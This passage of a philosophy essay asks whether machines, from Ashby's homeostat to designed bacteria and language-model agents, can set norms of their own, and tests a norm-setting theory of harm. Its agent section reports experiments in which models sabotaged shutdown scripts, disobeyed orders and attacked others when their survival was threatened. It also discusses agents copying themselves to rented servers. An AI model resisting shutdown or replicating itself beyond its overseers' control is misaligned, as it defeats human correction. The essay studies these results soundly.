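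Wolfe is right that Canguilhem wavers, and only the bold position could rule out machines having norms of their own. To defend it, Canguilhem would have to say which features of organisms give them norms. His best candidates are self-construction and self-repair, but we can look for these in anything, including a machine.

### How far down does norm-setting go?

Canguilhem was also unclear about which living things set norms. He credited even an amoeba with preferences, but wrote that living things, amoebas included, know health and illness only through experience, which he described as first of all an ordeal that one feels. Wolfe asks whether ticks and woodlice would count, and observes that Canguilhem sometimes argues from cells or malformed animals but is mostly interested in persons.

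If setting norms requires only preference, in the modest sense that doesn't require feeling, then plants set norms too, for example when they close their leaf pores in a drought. A virus particle outside a cell does not, because it does nothing to maintain itself. Single cells would also set norms, so a cancer cell that resists the body's signals to die would have a norm that conflicts with the patient's. This is a strange result for Canguilhem, who said that an organism's purpose is present in all its parts, though he could reply that cancer is a disease partly because this has stopped being true.

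On this reading, a machine with norms of its own would need to produce and repair itself, and to respond to its surroundings in ways that kept it going. It would not need to be conscious. Such a machine would be very hard to build, but nothing in Canguilhem's view of nature makes it impossible.

If setting a norm instead requires felt experience, then amoebas and plants probably can't do it, and norm-setting no longer belongs to life as such. Machines would be excluded only if they could not feel anything. Canguilhem never argues for that directly, and the facts about spare parts and sea urchins are irrelevant to it. He can't include amoebas by the weaker standard and exclude machines by the stricter one.

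Canguilhem has only one argument that excludes machines in principle, which is that a thing has no norm of its own if all its standards come from the people it serves. This holds for a car, a thermostat and a much more powerful computer, as long as they are only tools. But something that people produce for their own use may be more than a tool, as the dairy cow shows. To find out, we have to look at what it does, and on that point Canguilhem could report only that no machine he knew of built or repaired itself.

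## Could an engineered system set its own norms?

Canguilhem never said exactly what a machine would have to do to have its own norms, but we can reconstruct four tests from his and Goldstein's account of living things.

1. The system maintains itself. Its own activity produces or repairs the parts and conditions on which its existence depends.
2. Success and failure bear on its continued existence. What it does well helps to keep it going, and what it does badly can end it.
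3. It can adopt new stable states when its old ones fail.
4. No designer wholly fixes the standards by which its states count as better or worse.

We can call these the tests of self-maintenance, stakes, flexibility and independence. They are not equally important. Canguilhem thought that a sick organism still has a norm, even if it can tolerate only one, so an inflexible system still has norms, though they may be poor. A system with no stakes is more like a magnet, which loses nothing whether it attracts or repels.

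Wolfe gives a reason to be careful with lists like this. He thinks theorists such as the biologist Francisco Varela are mistaken to list features that supposedly make living things unique while also appealing to Kant, who denied that we can define an organism that way. The four tests avoid part of this difficulty, because a machine might pass them. But they still depend on the assumption that having norms is a fact about a thing and not only about how we look at it.

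### Self-production and adaptivity

Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components, and these components keep that network running and separate it from its surroundings. A bacterium, for example, makes the proteins that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the proteins together. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars and not factories.

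The philosopher Hans Jonas had already connected this kind of activity with norms. A stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but an organism has to keep replacing its own material in order to exist, and it can fail to do so.

However, self-production alone distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. A bacterium in weak sugar solution and one in rich solution may both be producing themselves, so autopoiesis alone gives no sense in which either is better off. Di Paolo (2005) argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that an organism also needs what he called *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limits of its existence, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous changes. For example, we start to shiver well before our temperature has fallen far enough to kill us.

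Barandiaran and Moreno argue that metabolism may be enough to explain where norms come from, but that adaptivity also requires a regulating subsystem that is partly independent of the processes it regulates. This makes sense because a regulator that ran down along with the rest of the cell would be weakest when the cell most needed it.

These limits define the system's *viability*, the range of internal and external conditions within which it can continue to exist. Engineers and biologists often draw viability as a region on a graph. The axes might be an animal's levels of food and water, and the animal dies if those levels move outside the region.

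Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, found two faults in this picture. First, if crossing the edge means death, the picture leaves out an animal that is in trouble but can still recover, and Di Paolo's definition did not say how close to the edge counts as close. Second, modellers usually either drew the edge themselves and studied how an animal stays inside it, or studied how a metabolism produces an edge and ignored behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted one model that covered both how the edge is produced and how an animal stays inside it.

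### A simulated cell that can starve

Their model cell has only two quantities. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism, and *F* is the concentration of food. The chemicals in A turn food into more A, but A also breaks down into waste. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes at the rate

½FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is the production of new A from food. The second is the reverse reaction, which stops A from growing forever, and the last is decay.

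Suppose we hold the food at 1.4. If A starts at 1, decay outpaces production and A falls to zero. If A starts at 3, production exceeds decay and A rises to about 7.57. The threshold between these outcomes is about 1.76. So whether 1.4 is enough food depends on the condition of the cell. This resembles Canguilhem's view that neither an environment nor a body is normal by itself.

If the food stays below about 1.1, the cell dies however much A it starts with. This limit comes from the reaction rates, not from someone drawing it on the graph, and different rates would move it.

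Barandiaran and Egbert use these facts to divide the cell's living states into three regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it will die if nothing changes, but more food could still save it. In the *terminal* region, it will die even if given more food, because food cannot enter the cell fast enough to make up for the decay.

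At each point in the precarious region, there is a smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call the set of these increases the *normative field*. The increase is small for a cell with plenty of A in surroundings slightly short of food, and large for one with little A and little food. This gives them the degrees of better and worse that autopoiesis alone lacked.

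They then let the cell move around a patch of food that is richest in the middle. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, the cell swims straight while the food is increasing and turns in a random direction when the food is decreasing. They also added small random errors to the cell's measurement of this change. In a sample of three runs, one cell died after starting too far out. Another began in the precarious region, swam the wrong way for a while, reached safety, left it and finally returned.

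Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as *norm-following* if it changes the cell's food supply in the direction that the normative field requires. By this definition, the second cell made mistakes, although it survived. A cell can also follow the norm and still die.

A simpler version, in which the cell always swims directly towards the centre, shows this. A cell with 5 units of A will die if it stays where the food level is 1.0. If it swims inwards at the model's speed, it reaches a food level above 1.1 with about 4.5 units of A left, and recovers. A cell that starts at the same place with only 2 units swims inwards at the same speed but starves before the food is rich enough to save it.

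### Does the simulated cell have norms?

Barandiaran and Egbert say that a norm is a fact about what would happen to the cell under various conditions and what would have to change for it to live. In their view, a norm is not a mechanism inside the cell and does not cause anything. This helps explain how an amoeba could have norms without being aware of them.

But it also lets very simple systems have norms. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs. If we put a jar over the flame, it will go out unless we lift the jar in time, so we could work out a viable region and a normative field for the flame too. The chemical part of the model is much like a flame, and Barandiaran and Egbert concede that one self-feeding reaction doesn't make a biological individual. A flame differs from an organism mainly in what it can do about its condition, which is why Di Paolo's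 requirement of adaptivity matters.

The moving cell does better than a flame, but its swimming depends only on the food outside and not on how much A it has left, so it would swim the same way whether it was flourishing or almost dead. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that it follows its norms blindly, and that it succeeds because in this model more food is always better. They suggest making its movement depend on A as well, and note that experiments have found many species of bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism. Their cell also fails the test of flexibility because it can't change its chemistry, whereas a real animal may come to tolerate a poison after gradual exposure.

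All of this describes the simulated cell as if it existed. In the computer, A is a number that a program updates. When A reaches zero, nothing in the computer has starved, and the researcher can reset it to 5 and run the program again. The simulation depicts a thing with norms, as a film about a famine depicts hungry people, but neither the number nor the computer has to find food to continue existing.

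A functionalist, who thinks that a system's organisation matters and its material doesn't, may say that this is too quick. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that only some simulations reproduce what they simulate. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator really calculates, because calculating depends only on organisation. Perhaps having norms also depends only on organisation.

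The answer depends on whether anything in the computer really maintains itself. In about 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a program in which short pieces of computer code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Code that made no copies died out when Tierra cleared space in the memory. The pieces of code were real patterns in the computer's memory, not representations of something else, and whether such patterns persisted depended partly on what they did. They are poor examples of norm-setting, because they did not repair themselves and Ray had written the rules for clearing the memory. But they show that being inside a computer does not by itself determine whether a system can set its own norms.

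### How engineered systems do on the tests

The verdicts below concern systems that people have actually built, and some of them are matters of degree.

| System | Self-maintenance | Stakes | Flexibility | Independence from its designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat, an electrical machine of the 1940s | No | No | Yes | Only in how it meets a given standard |
| Robots that walk again after damage | Mostly no | No | Yes | Only in how they meet a given standard |
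| Neural networks with built-in needs | No | Slight | Yes | Very little |
| Bacteria with a designed genome | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Language-model agents | No | Mainly through people's decisions | Yes | Partial |

### The homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine could adapt without anyone telling it how. He was interested in what he called *essential variables*, quantities such as blood sugar that an animal must keep within limits to live. Ashby (1952) describes the machine in detail in *Design for a Brain*.

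The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and this current pushed the other units' magnets. With some connections, the pushes cancelled out and all four magnets settled at the centre. With others, each push made the next one stronger, and the magnets swung further and further out.

When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch changed that unit's connections to the next of 25 settings. Ashby had taken the values for these settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. The machine kept changing its settings until a combination brought the magnets back.

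In one trial, Ashby used a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet outwards. The first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. He compared this with an autopilot connected to a plane's controls the wrong way round. The autopilot will roll the plane further over until it crashes, whereas a homeostat would eventually change its own response.

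In another trial, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the machine found new settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again. Goldstein's patient with the tilted head likewise fell back into disorder when a physician straightened the head.

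The homeostat is therefore flexible, even if it finds its new states by chance. But it has nothing at stake, because it will not die if its magnets' angles, which stand in for essential variables, go past 45 degrees. Ashby chose that limit and could have set it at 30 degrees instead.

Ashby compared the homeostat with *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached by its foot inside a tube. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains over one, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried the grains to its mouth, and then shrank into its tube. After many contractions, it broke loose and swam away to make another tube. Ashby thought that *Stentor* was going through its possible responses much as the homeostat goes through its settings. But *Stentor* can't feed while it is shrunk into its tube, so this response deprives it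 of food it needs, while the homeostat loses nothing by trying a bad setting.

Later engineers used the homeostat to control mobile robots. In *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, Battle applied the original design to a simulated robot that had to stay near a light. The robot took longer as he added units. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle (2015) used a physical robot that could travel in two directions and turn. The light matters to these robots only because Battle decided that it should. It would matter more if a robot ran on solar cells and stopped in the dark, though the robot would still depend on someone else to repair it.

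### Robots that recover from damage

Robots have since become much better than the homeostat at finding new ways to act after an injury. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its body by moving and measuring the results. When they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model of itself and used the new model to find another way of walking.

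Antoine Cully and colleagues, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), made recovery much faster. Before the robot walked, a computer simulated its undamaged body and found about 13,000 ways for its six legs to move. After damage, the robot tried a gait that had been fast in simulation, measured its actual speed and used the result to choose the next one. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes, even with a leg missing. In 2025 the company Skild AI demonstrated a controller trained on a huge variety of simulated bodies, and reported that the controller kept robots moving after a motor jammed or a leg broke.

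A limping robot looks much like Goldstein's patients, who also reached a new order without recovering their old abilities. But Cully and the other researchers chose forward speed as the measure of success. If they had rewarded graceful falls, the same method would have found those instead. And a robot that never walks again is no worse at keeping itself in existence, because walking never fed or repaired it.

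*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues, comes closer to self-maintenance. Their robots consist of bars that can lengthen, shorten and join end to end with magnets. Several bars can assemble into a larger robot, which can then add other bars it finds. A pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two thirds faster. A machine that can replace its own parts this way could in principle outlast any one of them. But people still make the bars, including their motors and batteries, so the robot arranges its parts without producing them.

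### Machines with needs

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio thought that robots lacked anything of their own to protect. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. A soft body can stretch, tear and wear out, and the sensors would signal these changes to the robot's controller. The robot would have to keep its internal state within limits to keep working. Man and Damasio hoped that the robot might then evaluate events by how they affected it, and perhaps one day feel something.

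Their best-known later trial used a neural network rather than a soft body. In *Need Is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained the network to recognise pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. How the network classified a picture affected how quickly it could learn, so its mistakes could impair its ability to correct them. The researchers then kept changing which label went with which kind of picture. Networks with this arrangement adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

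Naoto Yoshida and colleagues gave simulated robots more recognisable needs in *Emergence of Integrated Behaviors through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis* (2024). A robot received a reward when its internal variables moved closer to set levels, and learned to behave differently depending on what it was short of.

These results are good evidence that giving a machine needs can make it more flexible, but weaker evidence that the needs are its own. In the picture experiment, unlike in the homeostat, failure affects the system itself. But the researchers decided what effect each class of picture would have, and a network that learns slowly does not fall apart. Yoshida's set levels are even more like the 20 degrees on a thermostat. A robot with a set level for energy has a need in the stronger sense only if running out would damage it even if no one had programmed that level.

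Man and Damasio's original emphasis on materials was therefore sensible. If a robot's skin keeps water away from its circuits, a tear in the skin is bad for the robot even if the designer forgot to put a sensor there. To pass the self-maintenance test as well, the robot would have to mend the tear and find the material to do it.

### Engineered living cells

Biologists have built systems that pass most of the tests, but they started with living cells. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a genome they had designed and made chemically. They had removed every gene they could without stopping the cell from growing well in the laboratory, which left 473 genes, including 149 whose function they did not know. To get a living cell, they had to put the new genome into an existing bacterium of a related species.

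The resulting cell maintains itself whatever its designers want, and it dies if it fails to. Even if they wanted it to die, as a test of some drug, it would still repair its membrane and take in food. Like the dairy cow, the cell has norms of its own, although people decided nearly everything about its genome.

On Canguilhem's view, however, the cell's norms are poor, because it can live only in a very small milieu. It needs a rich broth and protection from changes that a wild bacterium copes with every day. Its designers judged genes by whether the cell needed them in the laboratory, so they removed much of what would have let it live anywhere else.

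In *Evolution of a Minimal Cell* (2023), Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues let a close relative of this bacterium evolve for 2,000 generations. Stripping down its genome had reduced its fitness by about half, and it regained the lost fitness as it evolved. As with the flies in the wind, the population changed without any single cell necessarily adopting a new norm.

In industry, a cell's norms can conflict with its designer's. Engineers often insert a gene into bacteria to make them produce a drug. Making the drug uses energy and materials, so bacteria that lose the gene grow faster and can take over the tank. These bacteria are defective by the manufacturer's standard, even though they are doing better than the others by the standard of their own growth.

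Other engineers build with whole cells. In 2020 Sam Kriegman and colleagues used a computer to design small clumps of frog skin and heart cells, known as xenobots, that could move across a dish. When the researchers cut one open, it closed the wound. Nobody had designed this ability to heal, which came with the frog cells.

A sceptic will therefore say that the engineers borrowed norms that were already there. That is fair if the question is whether people can create norms from scratch. Chemists have made some progress towards that too. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported tiny polymer sacs that formed from simple chemicals under green light, grew, and released material from which new ones formed. These sacs contain none of the molecules of living cells, but they barely regulate themselves.

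### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an agent, a program lets the model use tools to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. If an agent's first attempt to fix a piece of software fails, it will usually try something else. Canguilhem, writing in 1980, did not expect this kind of flexibility from a computer.

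An AI agent does little to maintain itself. Its model is a large file of numbers that does not wear out with use, and technicians maintain the machines that run it. The agent does not produce this file as it works, and the file remains unchanged when the agent stops, whereas a bacterium that stopped making proteins would soon fall apart.

Some experiments seem to show that agents nevertheless treat their own continuation as something to protect. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models easy maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer would shut down if the model requested another problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. In one setup, a model did this in up to 97 per cent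 of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told models clearly that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in their tests. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But Schlatter and colleagues also found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, so trying to complete the task may not fully explain the resistance.

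Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested something closer to hunger in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They put agents in a simulated world where each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. They did not tell the agents to survive. When food was very scarce, agents based on the strongest models attacked others in over 80 per cent of cases. The researchers also ordered agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison, and obedience fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent.

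The agents acted by a standard, since their behaviour changed in ways that would have kept them alive in the simulated world. But the standard probably came from human writing, which is full of beings that avoid death. When an agent's energy ran out, the program removed it, and nothing happened to the model that chose its actions. The behaviour is therefore good evidence that a model can reproduce what a living thing would do, but much weaker evidence that the model has anything at stake.

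Models do face consequences, as a developer may object, but these don't show that models have norms of their own. Training strengthens whatever led to success, and companies retire models that perform badly. People also throw away blunt knives, and we don't infer that sharpness is one of a knife's own norms. Models and knives are discarded for bad performance only because somebody decides that they should be, whereas a bacterium that fails to take in food dies without anyone deciding it.

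It is also difficult to say whether the norms would belong to the file of numbers, one running copy of the model, or the agent with its tools and notes. If we include the company and its data centres, the larger system repairs itself, and it depends on doing its work well because customers pay for it. But that system contains people, and its standards may simply be theirs. This problem arises much less often with organisms because an organism produces its own boundary.

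The evidence is mixed on whether a model's standards are independent of its developers. Developers choose what to reward in training, but they don't write the standards down line by line, and models sometimes learn to do things that their developers tried to prevent. But a standard isn't the model's own just because nobody intended it. It could be a production error, like marks printed too far apart on a ruler.

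An agent could come closer to passing the tests if it copied its file to a rented computer and paid the rent with money it earned. Whether it kept running would then depend on how well it did its work. The UK AI Security Institute tested parts of this process in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models of the time could do many of the separate steps, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Agents have improved greatly since then, so those obstacles are not a good reason to think an agent can't do this.

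Such an agent would have real stakes. It would still rely on people to make its chips and generate its electricity, but a tapeworm also relies on its host for food and shelter. The tapeworm turns that food into its own body, though, while the agent would only pay to keep a file on somebody else's machine. By the test of self-maintenance, it would fall somewhere between a bacterium and a piece of code in Tierra.

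### Does a system have to be alive?

Some writers think tests like these miss the main point, because only life could have norms. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024) that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets both its goal and the world it works in from someone else. He adds that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on any suitable machine. But in a cell, the chemicals that carry information are also part of the body the cell has to maintain.

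The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). A brain cell sends signals, but it also has to keep itself alive, and Seth doubts that we can separate what a brain computes from what it is. He thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that machines would become better candidates for consciousness as they became more like living things. But his argument is about consciousness. Even if he is right that a machine without metabolism would feel nothing, it might still have norms, unless norms require feeling. On the modest reading of Canguilhem, plants have norms whether or not they feel.

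Functionalists reply that the right organisation is enough for a system to set its own norms. Christopher Langton, who helped to found artificial life in the 1980s, thought that life was a property of how matter is organised and not of the matter itself. If we replaced each molecule in a bacterium with an artificial one that did the same job, including making and repairing other molecules, the result would still take in food, mend its membrane and die if it failed to do so. It would be arbitrary to say that its norms had disappeared because its molecules were artificial.

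This example partly supports the functionalist, because it shows that norms do not depend on carbon chemistry. But the artificial bacterium still physically produces itself, so the example does not show that a computer would have norms if it calculated everything the bacterium does. A functionalist about norms therefore has to say which organisation matters. A system could keep the same computational organisation if other people supplied all its energy and repairs, but it would no longer be maintaining itself.

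Jaeger's argument is strong against a program that only calculates, but much weaker against a machine that makes and repairs its own parts. Margaret Boden drew a similar line in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) by distinguishing three senses of "metabolism". If it means only using energy, virtual creatures in a computer have it. If it also means having one's own supply of energy and managing it, some robots could have it too. In the strictest sense, it means using this energy to build and maintain one's own body through many connected processes, and neither virtual creatures nor the robots do that.

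Canguilhem's account seems to require something close to the strictest sense, though not necessarily with biological chemicals. Seth and Jaeger could still be right in practice if only something very like biochemistry can repair itself thoroughly enough. A cell replaces most of its molecules while it goes on working, and the robots that add whole bars to themselves are very far from that. But we would have to learn whether biochemistry is needed by studying materials, since it doesn't follow from the concept of a norm.

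The functionalist also objects to the test of independence. If a machine's standards are not its own because an engineer gave them to it, then an animal's may not be its own either, because natural selection gave them to it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that biological norms do come from selection, much as Wakefield traces a part's function to it.

Barandiaran and Egbert answer that this reverses the order of explanation. Selection favoured the heart's pumping, for example, because it was already helping animals to stay alive. A thing can therefore have norms because of how it works now, whatever its history. Even a bacterium that formed by chance, with no ancestors, would starve without food.

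This is a good answer, but it supports the case for machines as much as for animals. If history doesn't matter, neither does the fact that an engineer designed a machine, as long as the machine now keeps itself going. The test of independence must then be whether a system's standards would remain if its designer changed her mind, even if she gave it those standards. The homeostat fails because Ashby could have moved the limit from 45 degrees to 30 without making the machine any better or worse at existing. The bacterium with the designed genome passes because its makers, though they chose its genes, can't make starvation good for it by changing their minds.

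## Does norm-setting explain what harm is?

If running out of food is bad for a bacterium whatever its makers want, it seems natural to say that anyone who starves it harms it. Goldstein and Canguilhem wrote about illness and recovery and never offered a general theory of harm, but we can build one from what they said. Both described something a patient loses, whether or not he feels the loss. In a passage Veit quotes, Goldstein wrote that disorder is disease insofar as it endangers self-actualisation.

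On the resulting *norm-setting account* of harm, an event harms a being if it reduces the being's power to set norms, and with it the range of milieus in which the being can live. This account would fill a gap in definitions of disorder such as Wakefield's harmful dysfunction, which leaves each culture to decide what is harmful.

The word "reduces" leaves open what we should compare the being with. Suppose a girl's bones stay weak because she grows up on a poor diet. She can do more at ten than she could at five, so comparing her with her earlier self shows no loss. But the diet has harmed her, and to explain why, we have to compare her with how she would have been on better food.

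### One injury on three accounts

Philosophers who write about harm often start from the *counterfactual account*, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the *non-comparative account*, an event harms someone if it puts her in a bad state, regardless of how she would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman, who defends a view of this kind, lists pain, early death, bodily damage and deformity as examples of bad states. She has suggested that bad states are those that are worse in some way than the normal healthy state for the species.

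Consider a soldier, like those Goldstein treated, who has lost part of his frontal lobes to a shell splinter. Two years later he lives calmly in a hospital by a fixed routine, and he doesn't miss his old life because he can't imagine it.

On the norm-setting account, the splinter harmed him because he can now live on the ward but not in a town where shops close without warning and friends change their plans. His calm doesn't count against this, because it depends on other people keeping the ward as it is. The staff do not harm him by helping him keep to a routine, because this reduces the number of situations he meets but not the number he could manage. They would harm him if they kept him to it after he had become able to do more, and he lost that ability through disuse.

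We can't use the counterfactual account to decide whether the splinter harmed him until we add a theory of what makes someone well or badly off. If only contentment matters, he may be no worse off than he would have been as an anxious clerk in Frankfurt. If satisfying one's desires matters, he is doing well, because he has few desires and the hospital satisfies most of them. To conclude that the splinter harmed him, we need a theory on which abilities matter too. The norm-setting account could supply that theory by identifying what he has lost, so it fits quite well with the counterfactual account, which specifies what to compare him with.

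But the counterfactual comparison has a well-known difficulty. Suppose the splinter sent the soldier away from the front, and the next day a shell killed everyone in his trench. Without the splinter he would have died, so by this comparison it did him no harm and even benefited him. The norm-setting account gives the same result if we read "reduces" counterfactually, because a dead man sets no norms. We could say that the splinter harmed him in one way and saved him in another, but then we would no longer be comparing only how his life went with how it would have gone.

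The non-comparative account can explain the trench case, because brain damage is a bad state for the soldier to be in, whatever would have happened the next day. But the account needs a standard for which states are bad. If that standard is the normal healthy state of the species, it is the kind that Goldstein and Canguilhem refused to apply to individuals. Suppose an injury leaves a brilliant mathematician with ordinary ability. By the standard of the species nothing is wrong with her mind, yet she has lost a great deal.

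### Brief pain

A nurse vaccinates a woman, and the needle hurts for a few seconds. Afterwards her body can deal with an infection that would previously have made her ill. The norm-setting account implies that the injection benefited her, which is the right verdict overall. Now suppose a company develops a painless vaccine that works equally well. Almost everyone would prefer it, but on the norm-setting account she has no reason to, because both vaccines have the same effect on the range of conditions she can cope with. The account leaves out the pain, which was bad for her.

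A defender might reply that pain narrows our range while it lasts. A migraine may do so by keeping someone in a dark room all day, but a pinprick hurts without preventing us from doing anything. Pain's role as a sign that our range is about to shrink doesn't explain why it is bad either. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so the capacity for pain helps the rest of us keep our range wide. But a toothache is still bad for someone who has already booked a dentist and no longer needs the warning.

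Pain can therefore harm a being without affecting its power to set norms. At most, the norm-setting account describes one kind of harm.

### Painless death

A fit man of thirty dies in his sleep from a heart fault nobody knew about. Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for us, because we no longer exist once we are dead. Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that death is bad because it deprives us of the life we would have had. The norm-setting account fits Nagel's view, since death takes away all the man's power to set norms, whether or not he notices the loss. Non-comparative accounts have more difficulty explaining why his death harms him, because a dead man is not in a bad state the way a man in pain is.

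However, the norm-setting account can't measure the loss on its own. Suppose another equally fit man died the same night, but a flood would have killed him the next morning anyway. Both men lost the same power, but the first lost perhaps fifty years of using it and the second a few hours. So we also have to consider how long a being would have kept its power, and probably what it would have done with it.

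A dying patient in constant pain may want her life to end. Under the norm-setting account, her death is still a harm because it removes the little ability to adapt that she has left. Goldstein would probably have disagreed, since he left it to each person to judge whether a restricted life was worth living.

### A disability from birth

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of women took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy and had children with short or missing limbs. One such child grows up to be a lawyer, drives an adapted car and likes her body as it is. She never had long arms, so comparing her with her earlier self again reveals no harm. A comparison with how she would have been without the drug shows that it reduced what she can do in most surroundings.

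Another woman has similar arms because of a gene. If her parents had chosen a different embryo, they would have had a different child, so *she* would not have had a better life. The counterfactual account therefore cannot show that they harmed her. On the non-comparative account, her body is in a bad state, but she may reject this description. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off, although it can be bad for her in particular respects.

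Canguilhem's view that an anomaly is good or bad only in relation to a milieu helps explain harm. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, he observes that domestic animals live with anomalies that would have killed them in the wild, and that human surroundings shelter people similarly. If a town replaces its round doorknobs with levers, it widens the range of what a woman with short arms can do. If an architect later brings the doorknobs back, he narrows that range and so harms her without changing her body.

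This is one of the account's more attractive results, but it requires us to loosen the wording of the proposal. The architect has changed the number of places where the woman's way of doing things works, without changing how well she copes with new conditions. Similarly, a healthy prisoner may keep all his power to adapt but have only one milieu to use it in. To say that prison harms him, we must count the milieus actually open to him as well as his ability to live in others.

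### A tumour that does well

Henrietta Lacks died of cervical cancer in 1951, but cells descended from her tumour still grow in laboratories around the world. Cancer cells can also respond to a drug by making more of a protein that pumps it out, which lets them live in conditions that would have killed them before. On the norm-setting account, such a cell is doing very well, and an oncologist who treats it with a drug it cannot pump out is harming the cell.

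One might reply that the cell is only a part of the patient. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, argues that when a heart pumps blood, the animal benefits and the heart does not. That is sensible for hearts, but the cancer cell's pumps do nothing for the patient, so if anything benefits from them, it is the cell.

The norm-setting account does not imply that harming is always wrong, so its defenders can accept that chemotherapy harms cancer cells. This result would be alarming only if every harm gave us a reason not to cause it.

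### Which beings have interests?

But it is not obvious that anything can be good or bad for a cell. Philosophers usually ask whether a being has *interests*, or a *good of its own*. *Biocentrists* think every living thing does. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that it is hard to deny that plants have interests, because they obviously tend to maintain and heal themselves. Paul Taylor wrote in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that each organism is a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way.

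Others, including Peter Singer, think that only sentient beings, which can feel pleasure or pain, have interests. Joel Feinberg granted that a plant needs water but compared this to a car's need for petrol. The car can't run without it, but that matters only to people who want to drive.

Biocentrists reply that a being can have an interest in something without *taking* an interest in it. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, retells an example from the American philosopher Gary Varner. Jane learns that vitamin C is good for her and decides to buy some. If brain damage then left her unable to understand what vitamin C is, having it would still be in her interest. Goldstein's patients, who could not conceive of much that they had lost, support the same conclusion. But Jane and the patients can feel, so these examples show only that a sentient being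 can have interests it is unaware of. Someone who sides with Singer can accept that without granting any interests to a plant.

Biocentrists also have to explain how a tree differs from a car. Varner held that something is in a plant's interest if it helps one of the plant's parts perform its biological function, and like Wakefield, he traces that function to natural selection. Sunlight is in a tree's interest because it enables the leaves to do what they were selected for. Cars did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no such interests.

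McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, gives a counterexample to Varner's account. A plant evolved in a warm, wet climate, where the pores in its leaves helped to cool it by releasing a lot of water. The climate then becomes cool and dry. The pores still do what selection favoured, but the plant is now in danger of drying out. The norm-setting account gets this case right, unlike Varner's, because it bases harm on whether the plant can live in the new climate.

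### Do pots and pans have a good of their own?

Basl and Sandler argue in *The good of non-sentient entities* that if we explain the good of plants by selection, we have to accept that artefacts have a good too.

1. If a selection process gave a thing its parts because of what those parts do, the thing has ends.
2. A thing with ends has a good of its own, which consists in whatever promotes them.
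3. Natural selection gave organisms their parts in this way, and designers gave cars and thermos flasks theirs.
4. So cars and thermos flasks, like organisms, have a good of their own.

Basl and Sandler then look for a difference that would include the plants and exclude the flasks. They reject natural origin and freedom from human use, as we would expect from the examples of the designed bacterium and the dairy cow. They also think it makes no difference that an artefact's goals come from its designer, because if parents arranged for their child to want to be a musician, the child would still be the one who wanted it. They therefore accept that things can be bad for artefacts too. If human beings died out, they suggest, it would be bad for our cast-iron pans to stay soaking in water.

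Basl later turned this into a dilemma for biocentrists, as the review *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes. Biocentrists can give up the explanation by selection, which Basl thinks is the only one that could work for plants, or keep it and grant moral status to many things that hardly anyone wants to include.

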